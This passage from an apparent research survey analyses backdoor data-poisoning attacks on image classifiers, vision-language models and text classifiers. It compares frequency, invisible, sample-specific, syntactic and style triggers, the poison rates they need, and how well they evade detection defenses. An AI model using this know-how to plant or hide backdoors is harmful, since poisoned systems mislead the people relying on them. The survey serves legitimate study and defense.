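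The reported accuracies imply that the detector also flagged about 2 percent of clean images on CIFAR-10 and 12 percent on German traffic signs. If 1 percent of a dataset were poisoned, a false-alarm rate of 2 percent would flag about twice as many clean images as there are poisoned ones. The detector trained on CIFAR-10 flagged about 63 percent of the clean traffic signs. Further training on 100 clean signs and 100 altered ones eliminated most of these false alarms, but detection of the blended trigger fell from 96 to 46 percent.

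### Smooth triggers

A backdoor trigger can work without these high-frequency traces. Zeng and colleagues made one by using a trained network to find a smooth pattern that pushed images toward one class. When they poisoned 10 percent of CIFAR-10 with it, the attack succeeded about 95 percent of the time after one pass through the data, while the network's training accuracy was still below 30 percent. The final success rate was 97.25 percent.

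Patterns that Zeng and colleagues smoothed but did not fit to a network worked less well. Their success rate averaged 75.54 percent, and networks took longer to learn them. Clean accuracy averaged 76.29 percent, compared with 84.54 percent for the fitted trigger. Networks may therefore learn the fitted trigger quickly because a similar network already responded to its direction, not because it is smooth. Zeng and colleagues do not say whether the two kinds of trigger were equally strong, so strength could also explain part of the difference.

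The original detector relied on traces that smooth triggers lack. Retraining it on one filtered pattern did not help it recognize others, but after training on the fitted trigger, it detected 89.37 percent of images with filtered patterns it had not seen.

### The same trigger in different bands

In *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021) kept the size of the trigger fixed and changed only its frequency. Each trigger was a wave in the color channels, with two indices from 0 to 31 giving its frequency in the two directions of the image. They poisoned 5 percent of the training images, relabeled them, and trained a network with six convolutional layers. The table gives the results in percent.

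| Frequency indices | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6 | 84.2 | 84.1 | 81.5 |
| 4, 4 | 70.9 | 84.6 | 44.7 |
| 8, 8 | 13.7 | 82.8 | 77.1 |
| 8, 20 | 96.9 | 85.5 | 94.6 |
| 12, 12 | 90.4 | 86.4 | 96.7 |
| 12, 16 | 99.4 | 87.0 | 91.8 |
| 20, 20 | 99.7 | 86.0 | 95.2 |
| 24, 24 | 99.6 | 86.8 | 94.3 |
| 28, 28 | 99.9 | 87.0 | 98.7 |

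Triggers at the three lowest frequencies performed worst on both datasets. They also tended to reduce clean accuracy more. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 87.1 percent without an attack to between 82.8 and 84.6 percent. Greater overlap between clean and triggered inputs would lower both trigger performance and clean accuracy.

Within the low range, however, the attack's success does not rise steadily with frequency. On CIFAR-10, the attack almost failed at frequency (8, 8) but worked fairly well at (2, 6), where photographs vary more. Wang, Yao and colleagues give one figure per frequency and no measure of spread, so this difference may come from an unlucky run. The experiment also compares networks only after training, so it doesn't show how quickly they learned.

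When the poisoned images' labels are changed, success rates in the middle and upper bands are too close to 100 percent to show much difference. On CIFAR-10, a middle-frequency trigger at (15, 15) and a high-frequency trigger at (31, 31) both reached 99.90 percent. Wang, Yao and colleagues also tested a stronger trigger with correct labels, altering the poisoned images to make their natural features harder to use. The middle frequency then reached only 53.33 percent and the high one 94.89 percent. The advantage of high frequencies is thus clearest when the network can also predict the label from natural features.

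### How high frequencies get lost

The calculation assumes that the trigger reaches the network intact, but many ordinary processing steps weaken fine patterns. Halving an image's size by averaging 2×2 blocks of pixels removes a checkerboard completely but hardly affects a wave at frequency 1. Pooling layers can have the same effect, although a first layer that compares neighboring pixels can detect the pattern before pooling.

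Data augmentation causes a different problem because it can swap light and dark in a high-frequency trigger. Moving a 32-pixel-wide image sideways by one pixel shifts a wave at frequency 1 by about 11 degrees of its cycle but shifts a wave at frequency 16 by 180 degrees, which swaps light and dark. Mirroring a 32-pixel-wide checkerboard has the same effect. A linear detector would then receive opposite signals from different copies of the same trigger, while the squared detector in Seddik and Seddik's model would treat both copies alike. Random shifts and flips may therefore make the rule harder to learn without making it impossible.

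Lossy compression discards fine detail to save space. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (Li, Chen and Chen, 2026) found that compressing the poisoned data more strongly greatly reduced the success of many invisible triggers. Removing high frequencies from test images also greatly reduced their success, so the networks had learned to rely on those frequencies.

When Wang, Yao and colleagues blurred the training images with the smallest filter they considered, attack success fell from nearly 100 percent to 26.4 percent on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 percent on traffic signs. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell, from 87.1 to 69.7 percent, so natural fine detail seems to help classification. Some of this loss may also come from testing on sharper images than the network was trained on, since they mention filtering only the training data.

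Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *FreqDoor*, tested triggers of this kind on vision-language models, which generate text about images. Their trigger changes the amplitudes of some frequencies but keeps the phases, so the picture looks almost the same. The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, for captions of photographs from Flickr8k.

| Model | No processing | JPEG compression | Blur |
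|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 99.6 | 64.0 | 61.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 99.8 | 64.0 | 75.9 |
| LLaVA | 98.4 | 53.2 | 8.5 |

Blur nearly disabled the backdoor in LLaVA but left it mostly intact in InstructBLIP, so the effect of losing fine detail depends strongly on the model. Prodhan and colleagues froze the image encoder and the language model, training only the part that connects them. The encoders must therefore have passed on information about the trigger without being trained to detect it. But they poisoned 40 percent of the training examples, so the experiment gives little evidence about how few poisoned examples would be enough.

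### Frequency shortcuts without an attacker

Networks also rely on particular image frequencies in clean data. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) made four artificial datasets, each with four classes. One class in each dataset contained frequencies from only one band, which was the lowest band in the first dataset and the highest in the fourth. A ResNet-18 learned to recognize this class first in all four datasets, so it learned the most distinctive band first even when that band was the highest.

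In a set of ten ImageNet classes, zebra images had unusually high power at middle and high frequencies, while hummingbird images had low power at almost all frequencies. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues conclude that the network learned both classes early. Their evidence is somewhat uneven, because it is high precision for zebras (the network labeled few other animals as zebras) but high recall for hummingbirds (it missed few of them).

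To find out which frequencies a trained network needed, researchers removed one frequency at a time and recorded how much the loss rose. They then kept only the 5 percent of frequencies that mattered most for one class. When images contained only the zebra frequencies, the ResNet-18 still recognized 80 percent of zebras, but it also labeled 12 percent of the other images as zebras. These frequencies behave somewhat like a trigger, since they push unrelated images toward one label.

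Neither a larger network nor data augmentation reliably removed such shortcuts. A ResNet-50 relied less on the zebra frequencies but learned a shortcut for airliners. A network trained on pictures with altered textures learned a new shortcut for Siamese cats, based on shape. When only the cat frequencies were left in the other images, it labeled 55 percent of them as Siamese cats.

*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) extended the search for frequency shortcuts to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found them in both convolutional networks and transformers. Most corresponded to textures. The shortcuts improved the models' performance on new photographs that kept those textures and reduced it on sketches and paintings.

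Theory gives a reason for the dependence on the dataset. *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset* (2023) reports that linear convolutional networks use only the dominant frequencies of the patterns that distinguish the classes. He, Hu and colleagues give the underlying rule, which in simplified notation is

dp_j/dt = c · p_j · φ_j · (s − a)

Here p_j is the power of a filter at frequency j, φ_j is the amplitude of that frequency in the distinguishing pattern, s is the pattern's strength in the data, a is the part the network has already learned, and c is a constant. Because p_j appears on both sides of the equation, it grows exponentially. If one frequency has twice the amplitude of another, its power in the filter grows a hundredfold in the time the other's grows tenfold. The rule itself doesn't favor low frequencies, but they often have the largest amplitudes in photographs.

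The distinguishing patterns come from the average image of each class, where a trigger stands out. Most fine detail differs between photographs and cancels out in the average, but a fixed trigger does not. In the red-square dataset, 500 of about 5,450 images labeled "airplane" carry the trigger. If the trigger were instead a wave with an amplitude of one natural standard deviation, it would keep 9 percent of its amplitude in the class average, about seven times the typical size of the random detail left at that frequency.

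### Why "low frequencies first" does not rule out fine triggers

Spectral bias is a neural network's preference for learning functions whose output varies smoothly with the input. A function that detects a high-contrast checkerboard can be smooth even though the checkerboard itself has high spatial frequency, so spectral bias is no reason to expect finely patterned triggers to be hard to learn.

Triggers at high image frequencies can be easy to learn, even though Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that networks learned label waves more easily along directions of low image frequency. Their labels depended on differences among natural images, which are tiny at high frequencies, so a network has to magnify them to use them. A trigger adds a new difference, which stands out more where natural variation is small. In the worked example, this difference is eight standard deviations at frequency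 16.

A network can also learn a trigger with low image frequency very quickly, as the smooth trigger of Zeng and colleagues shows. High image frequency is one way for a trigger to stand out from clean data, but networks can learn a backdoor without it.

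## Whether hidden triggers are harder to learn

An attacker can try to hide a trigger in three ways. An invisible trigger changes an image so little that a person notices nothing odd. A rare trigger appears in so few training examples that nobody is likely to come across one. An inseparable trigger gives poisoned and clean examples similar internal representations in the trained network, so a defender who inspects those representations cannot tell the examples apart. On the simplicity account, invisibility and inseparability should make a trigger harder to learn only if they make it less predictive or less available to the network.

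### What people fail to notice

In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) introduced a trigger that slightly warps the whole image, and tested whether people could spot it. They explained each attack to 40 people and showed them 50 pictures of traffic signs, half with the trigger. The participants mistook 38.6 percent of the warped signs for genuine ones, where random guessing would give 50 percent. They made this mistake with only 8.7 percent of the signs with an opaque patch and 1.4 percent of those with another picture blended in.

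People therefore detected the blended overlay more reliably than the patch, yet *BackdoorBench* lists the overlay as invisible and the patch as visible. Such labels don't reliably predict which triggers people will see, and they are even less reliable for predicting which triggers a network can use.

### Faint overlays

Blending replaces an image x with x + α(T − x), where T is the overlaid picture and α is its visibility. This adds the same pattern αT to every triggered image and slightly fades the image itself. If α is 0.2 and the pixel values of T typically differ from their average by 0.25, the pattern changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.05, so its Euclidean length is 2.8. A 3×3 color patch with a contrast of 0.5 has a length of 2.6, so the overlay should be no harder for a linear classifier to learn than the patch, although it looks fainter.

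Several benchmark results agree with this. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) reported attack success rates of 99.9 percent for the overlay and 95.0 percent for the 3×3 white patch, using the default triggers of *BackdoorBench* at a poison rate of 10 percent. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in the *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*, varied the patch size on CIFAR-10. A single pixel reached 64.6 percent and a 5×5 patch reached 97.9 percent, still slightly below the overlay.

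In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), reducing the overlay's visibility had little effect on attack success. On CIFAR-10, attack success was 99.3 percent at a visibility of 0.1 and 100 percent at full visibility. But both rates are so close to the maximum that they might not show a difference in how easily the network learned the two triggers.

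Learning speed gives a clearer contrast. In *BackdoorBench*, the loss fell much faster on images with an overlay than on clean images, and faster still when the overlay was stronger or the poison rate higher. The trigger that networks sometimes learned slowly was the patch, which is easy to see. *BackdoorBench* attributes this to data augmentation, the random changes that training makes to images. Training commonly pads a 32-pixel image by four pixels on each side, then cuts out a random 32-pixel square. A 3×3 patch in the extreme corner survives intact in only 31 percent of these crops and disappears completely from 40 percent, so the network often trains on poisoned images that lack the trigger. At least three quarters of an overlay always remains.

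### Warps and sample-specific perturbations

A warp is harder to learn than an overlay for a reason unrelated to human eyesight. WaNet applies the same small displacements to every triggered image, but the resulting pixel changes depend on the image. At a point p, the change is approximately

m(p) · ∇x(p)

where m(p) is the displacement and ∇x(p) describes how brightness changes around that point. The change is large at a sharp edge and almost zero in a plain sky. Since brightness rises across some edges and falls across others, the changes largely cancel out over many photographs. A linear detector therefore has almost no fixed pattern to find, and the network has to learn features that respond to the warping itself.

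Networks learn the warping trigger when enough of the data is poisoned. Nguyen and Tran reached an attack success rate of 99.55 percent on CIFAR-10 with a poison rate of 10 percent and the attackers controlling the training process. Eight randomly chosen warps averaged 99.4 percent, so the result did not depend on a lucky choice of warp. Success was lower with very weak warps, apparently because the network treated the poisoned images as ordinary images with wrong labels.

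Hidden triggers are harder to learn at lower poison rates. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, gave most attacks only 150 poisoned images, or 0.3 percent of CIFAR-10. When they poisoned the data without altering the training process, WaNet needed a poison rate of about 2 percent to work reasonably well. Two other attacks, which use stripes and reflections, also needed 2 percent. But those attacks are weaker evidence about invisibility because they normally leave the labels correct, which makes any trigger harder to learn.

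Sample-specific triggers differ from image to image. One such attack, called SSBA or ISSBA, uses a neural network to hide the same short message in every poisoned image, but the pattern it adds depends on the image. With 150 poisoned images, Qi and colleagues measured a higher attack success rate for ISSBA (95.3 percent) than for a fixed overlay (89.0 percent). The ISSBA patterns probably share features because the same network produced them. Zeng and colleagues found that image generators leave characteristic high-frequency traces, and a classifier could learn to detect such traces without decoding the message.

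How easily a classifier can use them depends on whether it can adapt its features. Abad and colleagues tested both hidden attacks on pretrained networks whose layers they had mostly frozen:

| Trigger | Highest attack success, 0.5 percent poisoned | Highest attack success, 2 percent poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| SSBA | 50 percent | 90 percent |
| WaNet | 12 percent | 59 percent |

The patch reached 99 percent at the 2 percent rate. For SSBA, 250 poisoned CIFAR-10 images produced at most 50 percent success with mostly frozen features. Qi and colleagues trained the whole network and reached 95.3 percent with 150. The networks and image sizes also differed, but the direction of the difference agrees with Seddik and Seddik's theory that an attack can use a much weaker trigger when the network learns new features.

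Which triggers are harder to learn also depends on the network's architecture. In *BackdoorBench*, VGG-19 was generally worse at learning warps and sample-specific triggers than networks with residual connections, which let signals bypass some layers. The patch, however, worked especially well on VGG-19.

Hidden triggers are not always more fragile either. Abad and colleagues found that brief further training greatly weakened both SSBA and WaNet. But in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities*, further training on clean data cut the success of the visible patch from 95.0 to 1.5 percent, while the overlay stayed at 96.1 percent. A finding in *BackdoorBench* may explain this. Small changes to the weights could sharply raise the loss on triggered images for the patch, SSBA and WaNet, but not for most other triggers that were the same in every image.

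### Rare triggers

Reducing the number of poisoned images lowers the attack success rate much more for some triggers than for others. The table gives these rates, in percent, from Qi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments.

| Poisoned images | Patch | ISSBA | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | not reported | not reported | 69.7 |
| 100 | not reported | not reported | 81.4 |
| 150 | 99.9 | 95.3 | 89.0 |
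| 300 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 |

Here the patch worked better than the overlay, the reverse of the result with 5,000 poisoned images. The poison rate may not be the only reason, because the studies also used different networks and training settings. But a large, smooth overlay resembles the natural variation in photographs, and the theory of trigger direction predicts that such a trigger is at the greatest disadvantage when it is rare.

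Rarity can also make learning less stable. *BackdoorBench* counted how often a network forgot a training image, meaning that it classified the image as labeled after one pass through the data but not after the next. With an overlay as the trigger, networks forgot poisoned images less often as the poison rate and the overlay's visibility increased. They forgot poisoned images less often than clean ones only when the poison rate and visibility were both high enough.

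In return, a rare trigger is harder to find. The defense Anti-Backdoor Learning sets aside the examples with the lowest loss early in training. *BackdoorBench* reports that, against the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues, all 500 examples set aside were poisoned when the poison rate was 10 percent, but none were when it was 5 percent. This comparison exaggerates the effect of rarity, because the target class makes up 10 percent of CIFAR-10. At the higher rate, a clean-label attack would put the trigger on every image in that class, so the network could learn the class from the trigger alone.

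### Triggers that networks do not represent separately

A network turns each image into a list of numbers before its last layer assigns a label. In this representation, poisoned and clean images with the target label usually form two clusters. Some defenses look for the smaller cluster, but Khaddaj and colleagues point out that an attacker can violate an assumption these defenses rely on.

Qi and colleagues suggest that the clusters may form because the network needs a very strong trigger signal to outweigh the natural features, or because it learns a separate shortcut rule that uses only the trigger. In the second case, it would not need to represent a poisoned horse like a real airplane. Zhang and colleagues found that the gradients of the backdoor and the clean task are often nearly at right angles, which supports the second explanation. If that explanation is right, the separation is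 a by-product of the trigger's simplicity, and removing the separation should make the backdoor harder to learn.

To test whether separation is unavoidable, Qi and colleagues left the correct labels on some triggered images. The rule "if the trigger is present, predict the target label" no longer fit all the training data. The number of triggered images with the target label stayed at 150.

| Triggered images with correct labels | Attack success (percent) |
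|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0 |
| 50 | 86.5 |
| 150 | 76.5 |
| 300 | 65.6 |
| 450 | 56.5 |

Predictivity only partly explains the size of this decline. With 150 correctly labeled images, about half of the triggered images of horses, for example, had the label "horse" and half had the target label, so the training data favored neither label. With the same trigger strength in training and at test time, the attack succeeded 52.1 percent of the time, close to what an even split would suggest. The rates in the table are higher because the researchers used a stronger trigger at test time. This difference in strength does not explain the decline, since it was the same in every row.

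The correctly labeled images made the clusters overlap more. Qi and colleagues measured a silhouette score of 0.26 for the ordinary overlay and 0.11 for the version with 150 correctly labeled images, where a lower score means weaker separation. When they fitted a straight boundary using knowledge of which images were poisoned, they still found a difference between the groups, so the network had not merged them completely.

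The drop in attack success varied widely. In a similar experiment with patches, attack success fell only from 100.0 to 98.8 percent. With overlays, it fell from 86.4 to 82.2 percent on German traffic signs and from 93.1 to 60.8 percent on ten classes of ImageNet photographs. A strong trigger can apparently still work when it is much less predictive, at least if it is even stronger at test time.

Poisoned images were also harder to separate from clean ones when there were few of them. With 1,000 poisoned images, the trigger became much easier to detect again, even though the share with correct labels had not changed. But having few poisoned images was not enough on its own to hide them. With only 50, a defense based on clusters still found 84 percent of the images carrying an ordinary overlay.

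### Correct labels that sharpen the rule

WaNet also uses altered images with correct labels, but with a different effect. When Nguyen and Tran trained networks without these images, the backdoor worked about as well, but the networks did not learn the warp. They tested the networks with Neural Cleanse, a method that searches for the smallest change that moves images into a given class, and found only a few scattered points. They concluded that the networks had relied on pixel-level artifacts of the warping.

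They then added "noise" examples, which they warped in other ways and labeled correctly. These made up 20 percent of the training data, and examples with the chosen warp and the target label made up 10 percent. Only about 40 percent of warped CIFAR-10 images now had the target label, counting noise examples that belonged to the target class. General signs of warping, such as slight blur, therefore predicted that label less reliably than the chosen warp, which still always accompanied it.

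The trained network had evidently learned the more specific rule, since it correctly classified 93.55 percent of images with other warps, close to its clean accuracy of 94.15 percent, while the chosen warp still succeeded 99.55 percent of the time. The backdoor also worked on 96 percent of 50 warped images that the researchers displayed on a screen and photographed with a phone. Fine pixel artifacts would probably not have survived that process.

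Qi and colleagues' correctly labeled images made the trigger itself less predictive. WaNet's correctly labeled images made only a more available, competing feature less predictive, much like the clean number lists in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. This explains why they reduced the attack's success so little. But WaNet's poison rate of 10 percent is high, and the more specific rule might still take more examples to learn.

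### How much of the trade-off is real

Many comparisons of visible and hidden triggers also use different poison rates for different attacks. *BaDExpert* (2023) used 0.3 percent for one sample-specific attack, 2 percent for ISSBA and 5 percent for WaNet, plus another 10 percent of correctly labeled noise examples for WaNet. Each attack had a good success rate at these settings, so the results cannot show which trigger is easiest to learn. The rates are also not necessarily the minimum each attack needs. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, ISSBA succeeded 95.3 percent of the time at a poison rate of 0.3 percent.

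A comparison can also be unfair even when the poison rates are equal. *FRIB* (2022) reports that with 0.29 percent of MNIST poisoned, its invisible trigger succeeded 83.3 percent of the time and a BadNets patch only 3.3 percent. This contradicts the idea that invisible triggers are generally harder to learn, but the patch result is surprisingly poor. The poison rate corresponds to about 174 images, and Turner and colleagues needed only 75 for a very effective patch backdoor on CIFAR-10, a more difficult dataset. The BadNets baseline may have been a weak version of the attack.

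The same name can refer to different triggers. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) uses "Blended" for a 3×3 patch at 20 percent visibility, while *BackdoorBench* uses it for a picture covering the whole image. With the contrasts assumed above, the patch has a length of about 0.5 and the picture 2.8, so by the linear calculation the patch would need almost 30 times as many poisoned images. The networks in the 2026 paper had poison rates between 5 and 50 percent, so they provide little evidence about learning from a few examples.

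The simplicity account predicts that a backdoor is harder to learn when the pixel changes depend on the image, as in a warp, or when some triggered examples keep their correct labels. It should also be harder to learn when the labeling rule is more complex, even if the trigger stays the same. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) includes an example of this last case. A visible patch had a success rate of 93.8 percent when every triggered image received the same label, but 74.4 percent when the attacker's label depended on the image's true class. Some of this drop is unavoidable because the network also has to recognize the true class, which it did for about 92 percent of clean images.

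The shortcut account does not predict that invisibility alone makes a trigger harder to learn. Wang and colleagues proved that even an arbitrarily faint trigger can work if it lies in a direction that clean data do not use. The strongest recent counterexample to the idea that hidden triggers are harder to learn is the faint checkerboard of Yang and colleagues (2026), which worked even though it was rare and the poisoned images had correct labels.

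## Triggers made of syntax, style and meaning

A red square or an inserted word is a fixed piece of the input. An attacker can also tie the target label to a property of a whole text, such as its sentence structure, style or topic, so the poisoned examples need not share any particular word. These abstract triggers can test the simplicity account, because two meanings of "simple" lead to different predictions about them.

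If a "simple" trigger means a small fixed pattern in the input, networks should learn abstract triggers slowly or not at all. If it means one that a given network can easily extract (one with high availability), the outcome should depend on the network. In that case, pretrained language models should learn abstract triggers readily because they have already learned a lot about grammar and style, while networks trained from scratch on the poisoned data should have difficulty.

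### A clause at the front of the sentence

*Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) used a sentence structure as the trigger. A paraphrasing program rewrote training sentences to begin with a subordinate clause, followed by a comma and the main clause. For example, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The researchers gave the rewritten sentences the target label and trained BERT and BiLSTM classifiers. BERT is pretrained. The BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads text in both directions, is not, although its word vectors may have come from earlier training. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with a poison rate of 20 percent for the syntactic trigger.

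| Dataset | Training examples | BiLSTM, syntax | BiLSTM, inserted words | BERT, syntax | BERT, inserted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 6,920 | 93.1 | 94.1 | 98.2 | 100 |
| OLID (offensive posts) | 11,916 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 99.2 | 100 |
| AG News | 108,000 | 98.5 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 100 |

These results count against both predictions, because the networks learned a trigger that is not a fixed pattern, and the BiLSTM learned it almost as well as BERT did. But a poison rate of 20 percent means between about 1,400 and 21,600 poisoned examples, enough for a network to learn even a fairly difficult rule. The results therefore provide little evidence about learning from a few examples.

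In 2023, He and colleagues tried lower poison rates with BERT. When 1 percent of the training examples were poisoned, the syntactic trigger succeeded 75.6 percent of the time on a larger version of SST-2 and 87.1 percent on QNLI, a dataset of questions paired with sentences. That 1 percent was roughly 670 examples in SST-2 and 1,000 in QNLI. Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 poisoned examples for their backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, though that model is much larger and the task was different.

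According to *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024), triggers based on syntax or style are less effective than single words. Researchers still use the same sentence structure as a standard test, usually with many poisoned examples. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (November 2026) put it in 10 percent of the examples outside the target class.

### Whether the network learned the structure

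The first prediction could still be right if paraphrasing leaves a small fixed pattern behind. In Qi, Li and colleagues' printed examples, the rewritten sentences open with "when", "if", "because", "as" or "that", and each has a comma after the opening clause.

He et al. looked for such cues by scoring each word on how far the labels of the examples containing it departed from the overall mix of labels. In SST-2, OLID and QNLI, about 99 percent of the poisoned examples contained at least one word with an extreme score. In OLID, only 1.1 percent of the clean posts did. Taken together, these words were almost as good a signal as an inserted trigger word.

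The word cues were weaker in AG News, where they appeared in 74.1 percent of the poisoned articles and 12.1 percent of the clean ones. The attack still succeeded 99.8 percent of the time. He and colleagues then removed every training article with an extreme word or grammatical pattern. About 1,550 poisoned articles remained, and BERT still gave the target label to 99.5 percent of the triggered test articles. Most of these test articles presumably contained the cues missing from the training data, so BERT must have learned a broader rule.

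That broader rule could be about traces of the paraphrasing program rather than sentence structure, because a machine rewrote every poisoned sentence and people wrote the clean ones. One result from Qi, Li and colleagues suggests this. They tried a plain structure, a subject followed by a verb phrase, that 32 percent of SST-2 sentences already have. At a poison rate of 20 percent, I estimate that between 44 and 67 percent of the negative sentences with that structure would have carried the label "positive", depending on which sentences the attacker poisoned.

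The attack still succeeded 88.9 percent of the time, so BERT evidently relied on something besides the structure. This closely resembles the WaNet networks that relied on pixel artifacts instead of the warp.

The structure did matter, though. When the researchers had the same program rewrite triggered test sentences into the plain structure, BERT's attack success rate fell from 98.2 to 62.0 percent, although the text was still machine-written. The remaining 62 percent is hard to interpret because the rewriting also lowered clean accuracy by almost 12 percentage points, and backdoors with inserted words ended up at a similar level, 58.3 percent. Translating the test sentences into Chinese and back left the syntactic trigger's success rate at 91.6 percent but cut that of inserted words to 49.9 percent. A rule tied to exact wording would probably not have held up so well, but a "when" clause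 often still begins with "when" after translation.

In *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024), Li, He and colleagues locate the trigger in function words and punctuation. In one triggered review, they kept "when" and the comma but replaced other words with clearly negative ones. The model still called the review positive, so the content words did not determine the label. The example cannot show whether the word "when" or the clause order did, because both stayed in place. Moving the "when" clause to the end ("there is no pleasure when you see a child suffer") would keep the word but change the structure.

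Rarer structures also made better triggers. When Qi, Li and colleagues switched from the plain structure to one found in 0.01 percent of SST-2 sentences, attack success rose from 88.9 to 96.9 percent. *BadNL* (2020) likewise reports that rare verb tenses work better as triggers than common ones. Predictivity explains this without appealing to simplicity, since fewer clean examples pair a rare structure with a label other than the attacker's.

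### Writing style

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, rewrote training texts in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare, Romantic poetry, song lyrics or tweets. They attacked three pretrained models, BERT and two related ones. With the style that worked best, the attack success rate was between 90 and 98 percent, compared with more than 99 percent for inserted words or sentences. They tuned the poison rate separately for each attack, so the comparison does not show how many examples each trigger needs.

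The attackers also trained the model to tell poisoned texts from clean ones. For BERT on SST-2, this raised attack success from 92.2 to 94.7 percent. It did not change the success rate of a trigger made of inserted words, which was already 100 percent. Qi, Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra training helps with complex features that a model might otherwise neglect.

Before planting a backdoor, they measured how accurately BERT could learn to distinguish each style from the original text:

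| Style | Recognition accuracy (percent) | Attack success (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Bible | 94.7 | 94.7 |
| Poetry | 93.1 | 91.6 |
| Shakespeare | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Lyrics | 92.6 | 91.5 |
| Tweets | 78.4 | 72.3 |

This fits the second prediction, but the first four styles are so similar on both measures that the evidence for the relationship comes mainly from the tweet style. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) adds that a style's effectiveness depends on how much it differs from the dataset's ordinary text. The same style can therefore be easy to recognize in one dataset and hard in another.

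*Hidden Killer* includes a similar test for syntax. A small classifier that read the networks' internal representations recognized triggered sentences with 96.6 percent accuracy for BERT and 78.4 percent for the BiLSTM. Qi, Li and colleagues conclude that BERT is better at learning syntax and therefore more vulnerable. However, they tested networks that already had the backdoor, so BERT's better recognition could be a result of learning the trigger rather than the cause.

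People were much worse at spotting these triggers than inserted words. When annotators tried to pick out 40 rewritten reviews among 160 normal ones, their F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for the rewritten reviews was 9.9 percent for syntax and 15.1 percent for style. For inserted words, it was above 70 percent in both studies.

### Errors that need no backdoor

Rewriting a text can change the predicted label even if nobody has poisoned the model. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, therefore also tested clean models on the triggered texts, and they propose subtracting the clean model's rate from the backdoored model's rate. The difference can be misleading when the clean model's rate is high, because the backdoor then has little room to raise it. The last column of the table instead shows the difference divided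 by the share of texts that the clean model did not assign to the target label. This calculation assumes that the backdoored model still assigns the target label to every text that the clean model did.

| Trigger, network and dataset | Clean model (percent) | Backdoored model (percent) | Share of remaining texts changed (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words, BERT, SST-2 | 8.9 | 100 | 100 |
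| Syntax, BERT, SST-2 | 25.5 | 98.2 | 98 |
| Syntax, LSTM, SST-2 | 47.6 | 93.1 | 87 |
| Syntax, LSTM, AG News | 4.8 | 98.5 | 98 |
| Bible style, BERT, AG News | 83.3 | 97.6 | 86 |
| Bible style, BERT, SST-2 | 80.0 | 94.7 | 74 |
| Lyrics style, BERT, SST-2 | 85.3 | 91.5 | 42 |
| Bible style, BERT, hate speech | 89.6 | 90.7 | 11 |

By this measure, the syntactic backdoor is strong, while the style backdoor ranges from fairly strong to almost absent. BERT's advantage over the LSTM also becomes clearer on the small SST-2 dataset. On AG News, the LSTM did very well without BERT's pretraining, perhaps because it had about 15 times as many poisoned examples to learn from as on SST-2.

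Shen and colleagues give two reasons for the high clean rates. Some rewritten texts look unlike anything in the training data, and some rewriting changes the meaning so that the target label is correct. Human judgments support the second reason. Qi, Chen and colleagues found that only 49.5 percent of the style-transferred reviews that fooled a clean model still expressed the original sentiment. This sample includes only successful attacks, so it probably overstates how often rewriting changes the meaning.

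But the clean rates for style may be too high. Shen and colleagues report that a clean BERT assigned the target label, "World", to 86.8 percent of AG News articles in the style of song lyrics. About three quarters of the articles belong to other categories, so this style alone should make BERT misclassify at least 65 percent of the whole dataset. Yet Qi, Chen and colleagues fooled BERT only 58.4 percent of the time, even though they tried several styles on each article, with up to 50 attempts. If the clean rates are too high, the style backdoors are stronger than they appear in the table.

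Published clean rates for syntactic triggers also conflict. On OLID, Shen and colleagues report 3.8 percent for BERT, and He and colleagues report 59.0 percent. The disagreement hardly affects the conclusion here, because by either set of figures the backdoor changed about 99 percent of the remaining texts.

### What pretraining could contribute

Independent evidence suggests that subordinate clauses are hard to learn from little text. *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (2019) tested whether language models predict a main clause after an opening such as "when" or "as". A model that has learned this rule should assign a low probability to the sentence ending before a main clause appears. A small LSTM showed no sign of having learned it. The paper concludes that learning the rule seems to require either a lot of training text or built-in knowledge of grammar.

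A network could detect the trigger in *Hidden Killer* with less grammar than this, by looking for an opening "when" and a comma a few words later, whatever comes next. The BiLSTM may have learned only this, which would explain how it succeeded without BERT's pretraining. The attacker made the trigger by changing sentence structure, but a network may detect it with a much simpler rule.

### Triggers with more than one part

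Some attackers combine several conditions. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) pairs the same clause structure with the subjunctive mood, the verb form in "if I were you". If the two features always appear together in the poisoned examples and hardly ever appear in clean ones, a model can fit the training data equally well by responding to the structure, to the mood, or only to both together.

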